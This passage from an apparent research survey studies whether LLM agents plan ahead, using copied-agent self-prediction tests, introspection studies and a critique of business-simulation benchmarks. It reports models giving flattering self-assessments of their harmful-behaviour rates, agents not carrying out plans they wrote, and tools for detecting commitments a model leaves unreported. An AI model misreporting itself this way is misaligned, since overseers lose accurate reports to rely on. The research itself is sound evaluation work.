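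| Agent | Copy from this run | Another model | Copy from a different run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random on arrival | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always turns left | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers certain street names | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Settled on a route during this run | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The agent that prefers certain street names predicts its turn 40 points better than the other model does, even though it doesn't consider the junction until it gets there. Only the comparison with a copy from a different run reveals that it didn't plan the turn. A habit that depends on the agent's history, such as alternating left and right, could still be mistaken for a route chosen in advance if the other model doesn't spot the pattern.

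If the other model sees only the agent's actions, the agent's advantage includes whatever it gains from a plan in its written reasoning. If the other model also sees that reasoning, any remaining advantage has to come from the agent's activations or its habits. Running both versions helps show how much of the advantage comes from the written reasoning.

### Distance and equally good routes

At k = 1, asking the copy for its next action is almost the same as letting it act, so even a purely stepwise agent may have a large advantage over an outsider. The stepwise agent's advantage should shrink quickly as k grows, because each later action depends on results it hasn't seen yet. An agent that has already chosen its next ten stops should keep its advantage up to k = 10 and lose it soon after.

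The agent's advantage also depends on how obvious the right action is. If one route is clearly best, a competent outsider can predict it too, so the agent's advantage will be close to zero even if it planned the whole trip. An outsider can't tell from the task which of several equally good routes the agent will take, so the tester should include such choices and score them separately.

### Commitments that nobody wrote down

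Apart from small numerical differences, a language model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has processed, so two runs with identical text are in the same state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies this to a guessing game in which a model is asked to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Every game has the same text at that point, so the model can't have chosen 3 in one game and 8 in another. If it later names different numbers in different games, the difference came from randomness in the text it generated after "DONE". The paper uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating such a report as evidence of an earlier choice.

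The same reasoning sets a limit on the copied-agent test. If the tester continues the original many times from step t and it turns north in half the continuations, it had not settled on a direction at step t, and no predictor can be right more than half the time. If it turns north in 72% of them, a predictor that is right 70% of the time is close to the best possible. Repeated continuations can therefore show that an agent hasn't settled on a course, without asking it anything, but they can't show that it has planned one, because an agent with strong habits will also do the same thing every time.

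Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models hold a secret number in mind. After a model had supposedly thought of a number from 1 to 10, they asked whether it was 1, or 2, and so on, with each question in a separate conversation. They asked each question 200 times. If a model has one number in mind and answers honestly, its ten probabilities of saying "yes" must add up to 1:

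P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, which date from 2024 and 2025. These 11 said "no" to nearly every number. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.09, but its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Although a sum far from 1 is evidence against an honest commitment, a sum near 1 isn't enough to establish one.

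Huang and colleagues also had models pick a secret object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games, and they attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of size, weight and so on, GPT-4o still avoided contradictions in only 27.5% of games. Most of its contradictions would probably have happened even if it had firmly committed to an object, so contradictions are a poor measure of whether a model has done so.

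### Hidden reasoning as the place where a plan is kept

A model can keep a secret if it writes the secret somewhere it can read later. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open models host the game. After four turns, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fit the letters so far, and one of these candidates was the revealed word. The model passed if it said "yes" to the revealed word and "no" to the rest.

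Models passed 2% to 12% of games when they could see only the public conversation, and 82% to 98% when they also kept their hidden reasoning from earlier turns. In a similar game, where the model played a patient with a secret illness, keeping the reasoning raised the pass rate from 2–26% to 16–82%. Four memory systems that store and retrieve facts from a conversation mostly did no better than having no memory, because the secret had never appeared in the conversation.

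Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent limited to the public conversation can't keep a secret consistently. If two words fit the conversation so far, the agent's next reply has the same probabilities whichever word is the secret, but the rules may require a different reply for each word. The proof assumes the secret can vary between games with the same public text. An agent that chose "violin" every time could still reply consistently, because its weights would fix the word.

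In the copied-agent test, a copy without the original's hidden reasoning is therefore a different agent. Some chat interfaces discard that reasoning after every turn, so an agent using one may plan carefully at step t and have no access to the plan at step t + 1, unless it saved the plan in its notes or can work it out again.

An agent's activations can also contain a commitment when the text so far strongly favors one course. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to look for one in Qwen3-8B. A second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, reads Qwen3-8B's activations at points before the answer is written, so it can't infer the commitment from the answer's text. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies decisions that activations encode before written reasoning begins, and how disturbing those activations changes the reasoning. Such methods could reveal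 a course that an agent has settled on but fails to report when asked.

### Can models predict themselves better than others can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced a widely cited way to compare a model's predictions of its own behavior with an outsider's. They asked a model about the answer it would give to a hypothetical prompt, such as what the answer's second character would be, without letting it reason in writing. Without training on this task, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 70B on examples of its own behavior and GPT-4o on the same kind of examples of Llama's behavior.

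On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the stronger model, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain its lower score. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on another model's answers. Without any training on questions about its new behavior, GPT-4o made predictions that matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

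The advantage did not hold for every question. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict a feature of a long output, such as the main character of a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user, at 76.5% against 74.5%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, first working out the answer internally and then its second character. If so, the experiment shows that a model can access an answer it can produce in a single pass through the network, but not that it knows the tenth action it will take in a long task. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the further objection that a self-prediction advantage may reflect differences in how the two models were trained. A tester can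 reduce this problem by choosing an outside model as similar to the agent as possible, such as the same model from slightly earlier in training.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested predictions further ahead, using models with no special training for the task. In one task, a model had to name a particular word of the answer it was about to give. The word could be any of the first ten according to the main text, but only one of the first three according to the appendix. In another task, the model had to predict how it would divide its probability between two options in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. It had to make both predictions without writing out any reasoning.

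Models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the comparison pools four tasks, two of which don't test forecasting. In one, a model identifies which prompt produced a text, and in the other it guesses a word from its own clues. On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would conclude after reasoning were closer to those conclusions than its immediate answers were. It may have been able to predict where its reasoning would lead. It may also have given less extreme probabilities when asked to imagine careful reasoning, which could reduce the measured distance because the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

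### A general theory of AI assistants

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the least encouraging result. It asked 12 models, counting reasoning settings separately, to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, which covered topics such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules during agent tasks. The models predicted rates, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

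| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The predictions in the last three rows of the table don't use the model's knowledge of itself, yet all of them did at least as well as its self-predictions. Someone who saw only the 0.24 might have mistaken it for evidence of self-knowledge. Newer, larger models were better at predicting AI behavior in general, but not their own in particular. Models also described themselves flatteringly, giving rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

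These results don't directly refute the idea behind the copied-agent test, because the models predicted a rate rather than a single later action, and in the agent tasks they saw only the opening situation. The results do suggest adding a baseline in which the tester asks the copy what a capable agent would do from the same point. They also suggest using choices with no moral weight, such as which of two equally long streets to take, so that flattery can't distort the answer.

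### Predicting the next tool call

Engineers have run a test very similar to the copied-agent test to save time. An agent often waits for a search or a database to respond, so software that guesses the next call can start it early. In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) paused an agent just before each tool call, asked for a prediction from the same transcript, then let the agent continue without seeing the prediction. They counted a prediction as correct only if the tool and all its inputs exactly matched the agent's actual call.

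On multi-step search questions, Qwen3-4B correctly predicted its own next call 25.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the best outsider. On airline customer-service tasks, it was correct 37.2% of the time, compared with 25.4%. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had an advantage of about 11 points on both. However, the outsiders were smaller models from the same families, so part of each gap may reflect the agent's greater ability. An outsider at least as strong as the agent would make a fairer comparison. The tests also covered only the next call (k = 1), so even an agent with no lookahead could have had this advantage.

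In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) copied Qwen3-32B at the first word of its reasoning and forced the copy to name a tool immediately. In 74.6% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the benchmark (there were five), the copy named the tool that the original later used. These figures need a baseline, because an agent that nearly always uses the search tool is easy to predict.

The exact inputs were harder to predict. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the copy got them right 7.6% of the time at the start of the reasoning, 61.0% after seeing 80% of it, and 97.5% at the end. The model seems to have settled the kind of action early and most of the details while writing its reasoning. By the end, an outsider who could read the reasoning might have predicted the call nearly as well as the copy did.

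A tester can apply the same method to a longer task by copying the agent at several steps and asking each copy to predict the same later decision. If the predictions become much more accurate right after the agent compares two routes in writing, the agent probably made its decision during that comparison. If accuracy rises only as the decision gets near, the agent may not be choosing until it reaches that step.

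### Declared plans and executed plans

An agent that declares a plan is predicting many of its own actions at once. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* checks whether agents carry out their declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Depending on the model and benchmark, the share of runs that met this standard ranged from 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs to 67.9% for DeepSeek-V4 on one set of web tasks.

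On another set of web tasks, Qwen3.6-35B kept the order of longer plans less often: 62.4% of plans with fewer than four steps, 31.5% of those with four or five, 17.9% of those with six or seven, and 8.6% of those with eight to ten. A constant chance of dropping or misplacing each step would produce much the same decline, so the decline doesn't necessarily show a limit on how far ahead the model can plan. If each step had a 77% chance of being kept in its place, plans of 4.5, 6.5 and 9 steps would keep their order 31%, 18% and 10% of the time.

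The agents could see their plans throughout, so the experiment measures whether they followed their own written instructions, much as in the supplied-plan tests. A run that departs from its plan isn't necessarily a failure, because the agent may have learned something that made the plan obsolete. To measure foresight, the tester can have a copy of the agent write the plan, then run the original without showing it the plan. Any match between the plan and the original's actions then can't come from rereading the plan, and the tester can measure how accuracy falls with each later step.

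### When predictions and planning come apart

A stepwise agent can predict its own later actions well. Suppose the migration agent builds compatibility layers out of habit. If a tester asks a copy at the start what it will do after reading the repository, the copy can work out that it would then build the layer, and say so. The copy has looked ahead because the tester asked it to, but the original never needed to. Reflexes are easy to predict, and Bai and colleagues describe tool choice on one benchmark as close to a reflex when the model doesn't reason first.

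Requiring an immediate answer makes this kind of simulation harder, especially at large k, because models can follow only short chains without written reasoning. But the copy may not need to simulate every step if it can skip to the later situation and predict its action there. The tester can measure how well self-prediction works without planning by using a control of known type, such as the same language model trained to act immediately on learned values. If the control predicts its own actions ten steps ahead as well as the tested agent does, the agent's score is not evidence of planning.

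A planner can also fail the test. The Sokoban network has routes in its activations but cannot answer questions about them. An agent that simulates several futures before each move and commits only to the first move may have no fixed tenth move to report. And an agent with a complete plan will change it if a road turns out to be closed, which makes its original prediction wrong even though it had planned ahead. The tester can limit the last problem by using an environment with no surprises between the question and the decision.

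An agent that accurately predicts a course of action it hasn't written down may still have considered only that one. To test whether it compared alternatives, the tester can tell one copy of the agent that its chosen street is closed and ask which street it would take instead, then rerun the original with the same street closed to see whether the prediction holds. A correct prediction would suggest that the agent can evaluate an alternative, although it may have done so only when asked.

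Training can also improve self-prediction with little improvement in task performance. Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict its own next tool call. Its average prediction accuracy rose from 29.1% to 61.2%, while its task success rate rose only from 26.4% to 27.7%. If a new version of an agent predicts itself much better than the old one, it may have become better at describing its habits without improving at planning.

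## Checking whether an existing benchmark can decide the question

Most people who want to know whether an agent plans will look up its benchmark scores instead of building a new test. A benchmark's design determines whether its scores can distinguish internal planning from stepwise execution. A reader can usually tell whether they can from the benchmark's paper and a few logs.

### Seven questions

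- Does planning depth vary separately from task length? If longer tasks also have more distant consequences, success could fall because the agent is shortsighted or because it has more chances to make a mistake.
- Is there a myopic trap, and a matched version in which the tempting move is right? Without both, a fixed habit can pass for foresight.
- Can the agent undo its mistakes? If it can, it may succeed by trying things and reversing the ones that fail.
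- Does feedback replace foresight? An agent doesn't need to predict that a change will break something if a test suite reports the breakage a minute later.
- Could the agent already know the usual plan? It may have seen the plan in training, or the prompt or scaffold may supply it.
- Did the researchers repeat their runs and publish every action? Repeated runs help separate skill from luck, and logs can show where the first wrong decision occurred.
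- How much do memory and the scaffold contribute? If a different scaffold changes the score a lot, the score describes the whole system and not just the model.

Memory is easy to confuse with planning, because an agent that looks ahead can still fail if it loses its plan. In their survey *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues distinguish a task's horizon (how many steps it requires) from a model's context length (how much text it can attend to at once) and a system's memory (whether information persists between steps or sessions).

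### METR's tasks

The first version of METR's suite combined 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six of them take people 1 to 30 seconds and require the agent to make a single decision, such as which of several files probably contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems that METR counts as eight hours of work each. The 2026 version has 228 tasks.

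METR measured human times by having people with relevant experience attempt the tasks and averaging the times of those who succeeded. It used estimates for tasks without a successful attempt, which include most tasks of eight hours or more. Only five tasks are 16 hours or longer, so a single success or failure among them changes an agent's success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

Task length varies widely in this suite, but METR doesn't vary planning depth separately from length. Many of the tasks also let an agent run its code, read the errors and try again. In RE-Bench, the agent can usually check its score as it works, so it can find a good approach by trying several. The suite is stronger on repeated runs, since METR has published many of them.

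The suite would provide more evidence about planning if experts annotated its longest tasks. For each task, they could mark the earliest choice that determines success and check whether an error message would reveal a wrong choice in time to correct it. A tester could then separately score the tasks where no error message would come in time, although there might be too few of them for a firm conclusion.

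### Software and terminal benchmarks

SWE-bench, the best-known software benchmark, gives an agent a code repository and a real bug report, then runs tests on the agent's fix. The agent doesn't see these tests, but it can run the repository's existing ones, write its own and undo any edit.

Suppose a bug could be in any of four files. An agent that works out the effect of each possible change edits the right file first. Another agent edits one file at a time, runs the tests and undoes the change if they still fail. Both fix the bug, so they get the same score. Scoring the first edit would distinguish them, although an agent that had learned where such bugs usually occur would also tend to edit the right file first.

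An agent may also already know the fix. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that a substantial share of SWE-bench successes reflect weak tests or leaked training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited a human-screened version of the benchmark and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leaks raise scores and such tests lower them, whether or not the agent plans.

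In terminal benchmarks, such as the Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 described earlier, agents complete whole jobs on a command line. Some commands are hard to undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. But agents can still use error messages to correct many mistakes, and can often make a backup out of habit before a risky step.

Software work does have delayed consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. A tester could search such runs for early choices that no test would have caught, and build new tasks around them.

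### Four simulated economies

Simulations of business and strategy come closer to testing planning because they include delayed payoffs and choices that are hard to reverse. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has an agent run a company that sells software subscriptions, and *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has one run a startup that takes on contracts. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a football club. In *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026), agents trade resources and bid for assets in a game based on the board game *Sidereal Confluence*.

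| Benchmark | Length | What pays off late | Runs | Strongest results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | 500 simulated days | Research, product quality, reputation | 3 for each of 16 models | Claude Fable 5 turned $1 million into $12.6 million in its best run |
| YC-Bench | 1 simulated year | Trust with clients, more productive staff | 3 for each of 12 models | Claude Opus 4.6 turned $200,000 into $1.27 million on average |
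| FM-Bench | 20 simulated years, 340–400 stops for decisions | Youth academy, facilities | 3 for each of 15 models | Claude Fable 5 averaged 90.9 points |
| SidConArena | A fixed number of turns | Colonies and technologies that produce resources | 20 games between different models, plus games of one model against itself | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did best against themselves |

These delays can make a good strategy look bad at first. In Claude Fable 5's best run on CEO-Bench, its cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as it spent money on acquiring customers and developing the product. An agent that only protected its cash would have looked better at that point. But an agent with a habit of investing early would also have spent the money, and the benchmark has no matched version in which early investment is a mistake.

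Only three models ended any CEO-Bench run with more than their starting cash, and four went bankrupt in all three runs. Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version, and none of the models they tested on it finished above its starting cash. Poor foresight over hundreds of days therefore can't fully explain the low scores.

### What else goes into the final score

On CEO-Bench, knowledge of the market can matter more than planning. A fixed set of rules finished with $15.8 million, more than any model, without comparing possible futures. The rules set prices once, spent fixed amounts on one group of customers and adjusted computing capacity to recent use.

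The comparison is unfair to the models, though. The rules used a table of how well each advertising channel works, which the models had to infer from sales data. Chen and colleagues also tried 24 versions of the rules over the full 500 days and kept the best one, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulation's chance events) as in the models' runs. This search compared futures before the run and stored the result in the rules, much as training stores the results of experience in cached values. The rules show that an agent can score highly without looking ahead during the run, but not that a stepwise agent could easily find such good rules by itself.

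FM-Bench shows the value of information more directly. A script that could read hidden facts, such as players' true ability and the lowest price a seller would accept, averaged 95.5 points, more than any model. A disciplined script without this access averaged 17.0. Some of this gap may come from other differences between the scripts, but the informed script bought each player with its first offer, while the typical model made about 30 offers for every player it signed.

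The prompt and scaffold contribute too. YC-Bench's system prompt gives the agent five steps to repeat every turn: browse the market, accept a contract, assign staff, start the work and advance the clock. SidConArena's scaffold has the model write a long-term plan at the start of each turn, then uses separate prompts for trading, production and bidding. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when Chen and colleagues replaced their scaffold with the models' usual coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. The models took fewer turns per simulated day in those tools, perhaps because the tools' prompts are designed for software work.

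### What the failures show

Feng and colleagues describe the clearest example of shortsightedness. An agent in SidConArena made choices that each seemed reasonable, such as saving resources, but it bought few productive assets early and had little to turn into points at the end. They present this as a representative pattern and don't report how often it occurred.

Mispriced trades could have the same effect. In SidConArena, agents bid for assets with tokens called ships, each worth about one unit. In one recorded trade, GPT-4o mini gave three units of industry for a single ship and judged the deal highly favorable. An agent that gives up too much for ships has less left to invest, however far ahead it plans.

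About a third of the clients in YC-Bench are unreliable. They offer attractive contracts, then increase the work so much that the agent almost certainly misses the deadline. These clients were the most common cause of missed deadlines, but agents can avoid them without foresight. One command lists past successes and failures for each client, so an agent only needs a rule to reject clients with repeated failures. Seven of the 11 models in this analysis also missed many deadlines because they assigned the wrong staff or spread them across too many contracts.

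Some agents wrote a sound strategy and then did not follow it. In one YC-Bench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct formula for checking deadlines and a rule to take one contract at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without inspecting any. He et al. call this a gap between reasoning and execution. But the system prompt included an instruction to run multiple tasks concurrently when possible, so Sonnet may have been following that instruction instead of its own rule.

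A similar failure in FM-Bench is harder to attribute to the prompt. In a version where the models competed in one league, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and in year 19 that it should spend its reserves on young players. It still finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent, so its written plans did not determine what it did.

### Do notes predict success on YC-Bench?

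He et al. say that scratchpad use is the strongest predictor of success on YC-Bench. The scratchpad is a notes file that stays in the prompt after the rest of the conversation drops out, by default after 20 turns. If they are right, the final balance may measure note-taking as much as foresight.

Their paper reports no statistical test of the claim, but it lists how often each model wrote notes and ranks the models by final funds. The rank correlation between note frequency and final funds is about 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The number of commands per turn predicts the ranking by funds nearly as well, with a correlation of about 0.58, so the data can't show which is the stronger predictor.

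The exceptions are large. Sonnet wrote notes more often than nine of the other models but went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Kimi K2.5 rarely wrote notes but came fourth. GLM-5 wrote notes about half as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but earned nearly as much.

More capable models may both take more notes and make better decisions. To test whether the notes themselves help, a tester could remove the scratchpad in some runs and give every model the same good notes in others. He et al. did vary how many turns stayed in the conversation. Increasing this from 20 to 30 turns raised GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds by 123% but made GPT-5.4 do worse. Changing the memory settings alone can therefore more than double a score.

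FM-Bench suggests that how much an agent writes is a poor measure of its memory. Its agents start each decision stop with a new conversation and carry their plans forward only in a notebook. Wang and colleagues compared each notebook with its version from the season before. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly added to old text, while Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote nearly everything. Claude Fable 5, which scored highest, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which came last, both fell in between.

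### Why scores rise under both explanations

A new model's score on these benchmarks should rise if it looks further ahead, but also if it makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, keeps better notes or has learned better rules about pricing. A higher score therefore does little to show whether the improvement came from internal planning or from more reliable stepwise execution.

Compound growth also turns small differences in skill into large differences in money. If one company grows by 2% a week and another by 3%, after a year the first is 2.8 times its original size and the second 4.7 times. An agent could gain that extra percentage point by assigning staff more carefully each week, without planning any further ahead.

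Low scores are hard to interpret too. On CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. All three runs used the same random seed, so the model faced nearly the same world each time. A final balance therefore doesn't show whether foresight made the difference.

### What these benchmarks are good for

A company choosing an agent to manage its stock may not care whether the agent looks ahead, as long as it makes good decisions in the conditions the company expects. For that purpose, a test that combines memory, market knowledge and execution is more useful than one that isolates planning. Long simulations also show differences that don't appear in short ones. On one FM-Bench seed, the ranking after five years correlated at only 0.19 with the final ranking, and the leader after both five and ten years finished 12th.

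Researchers can also collect evidence about planning while these simulations run. CEO-Bench has agents forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, forecasts from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much more accurate than those from three weaker models. Accurate forecasts show that an agent can predict how its business will do, but not that it compared alternatives. Chen and colleagues also measure planning by counting how often agents write the word "if", but a model can write many conditions without using them.

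The logs contain better evidence. On day 469, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program that projected its cash to the end of the run under several assumptions about how many customers would renew, including a case where it cut spending if renewals collapsed. The program is lookahead in written code, and a tester could change its output and let the agent continue to see whether the projection determined what the agent did next.

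The most useful planning measure in the four benchmarks is how agents invest near the end of FM-Bench. A new facility takes years to pay for itself, so building one in the final seasons makes little sense. Claude Fable 5 reduced such investments from 2.4 per season to 0.8, while Gemini 3.5 Flash increased them from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19. Models that cut back more tended to score higher (the rank correlation between change in investment and score was −0.58). With 15 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to −0.8, and the correlation was only about −0.3 on each seed alone.

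An agent might also cut back because it has run out of useful things to build. A tester could check this by telling the agent in some runs that the game lasts 30 years instead of 20. An agent that works out when an investment pays off should then keep building in years 17 to 20. CEO-Bench's 50-day and 500-day versions allow a similar comparison of how much an agent invests in the first few weeks. An agent that has learned a rule to invest less near the end would also pass, so the tester should include facilities that pay off at different speeds. With four years left, an agent that works out payoffs should still build a facility that pays for itself in two years but skip one that takes six.

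Researchers can also add process data to old runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* had a language model trace the first error in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 24 runs it occurred while an agent was choosing or revising a plan or action, and in 34 while an agent was carrying out an operation. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Many of these agents could have avoided failure by responding to evidence they already had, even though an early error with a late symptom can look like poor foresight.

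The logs also showed failures that the agents didn't cause. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had written.

### Turning YC-Bench into a planning test

YC-Bench is a good benchmark to redesign because its settings are adjustable, its runs are fairly cheap, and the same actions always produce the same results. The tester would first remove the unreliable clients and state the rules on trust and staffing in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to discover them. Three additions would then make the benchmark much better at distinguishing planning from stepwise execution.

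The first addition is a matched pair of opening choices. The agent has enough staff for only one of two contracts, which pay $9,000 and $5,000. Each starts a chain of contracts, and one chain ends in a contract worth $60,000. A list in random order gives each contract's number, its payment and the contract that must come before it. The $5,000 contract leads to the large one in one version, and the $9,000 contract does in the other. All other payments are the same in both chains. The score is how much more often the agent chooses the $5,000 contract when it leads to the large one than when it doesn't. As in the courier's task, an agent with a fixed habit scores zero. The tester uses chains of 2, 5 and 10 links and keeps the length of the year the same.

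The second is an announced disruption. Partway through the year, the agent learns that its most trusted client will close in 60 days. An agent that looks ahead should start building trust with another client, even though its usual client still pays better, while a reactive agent will switch only when the contracts stop. In one control, the client that closes is one the agent doesn't work for, and in another, there is no announcement. The tester can replay the agent's recorded actions and restore its notes so that every run starts from the same day and situation.

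The third is a supplied-plan condition, in which a search program with full access to the simulator works out which contracts to accept, when to start them and which staff to assign. The agent then carries out this plan for a full year, and the tester compares its results with those from runs without the plan.

Testing the opening choice takes only a short run, since the tester can stop once the agent has accepted a contract. The table's estimates for this run cover a twentieth of a simulated year. They are based on the average costs that He and colleagues report for a full run, $7.62 for GLM-5 and $86.07 for Claude Opus 4.6, assuming cost is proportional to simulated time.

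| Addition | Runs | Equivalent in full years | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched opening choices | 600 (2 versions, 3 chain lengths, 100 runs each) | 30 | $230 | $2,580 |
| Announced closure | 150 (3 conditions, 50 runs each, 60 days) | 25 | $190 | $2,150 |
| Supplied plan | 60 (30 with the plan, 30 without) | 60 | $460 | $5,160 |
| Total | 810 | 115 | $880 | $9,900 |

With 100 different contract lists in each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference in opening choices is at most 14 percentage points. For the announced closure, the margin is about 20 points if the tester records only whether the agent starts working for another client in time. For the supplied-plan runs, it is about 25 points if the tester counts how many reach a target balance, so with 60 runs the tester could detect only a large difference.

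These cost estimates are rough, since the cost of an Opus run varied by almost half its average. The tester also needs controls. YC-Bench already includes one, a script that always takes the best-paid contract, and the program that writes the supplied plans can serve as the planner. Both cost almost nothing to run. A control that acts on cached values would cost more because the tester would have to train it on ordinary versions of the benchmark.

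The same number of full-length runs would cost far more on some other benchmarks. Claude Fable 5's best run on CEO-Bench cost $265, so 115 runs at that price would cost about $30,500.
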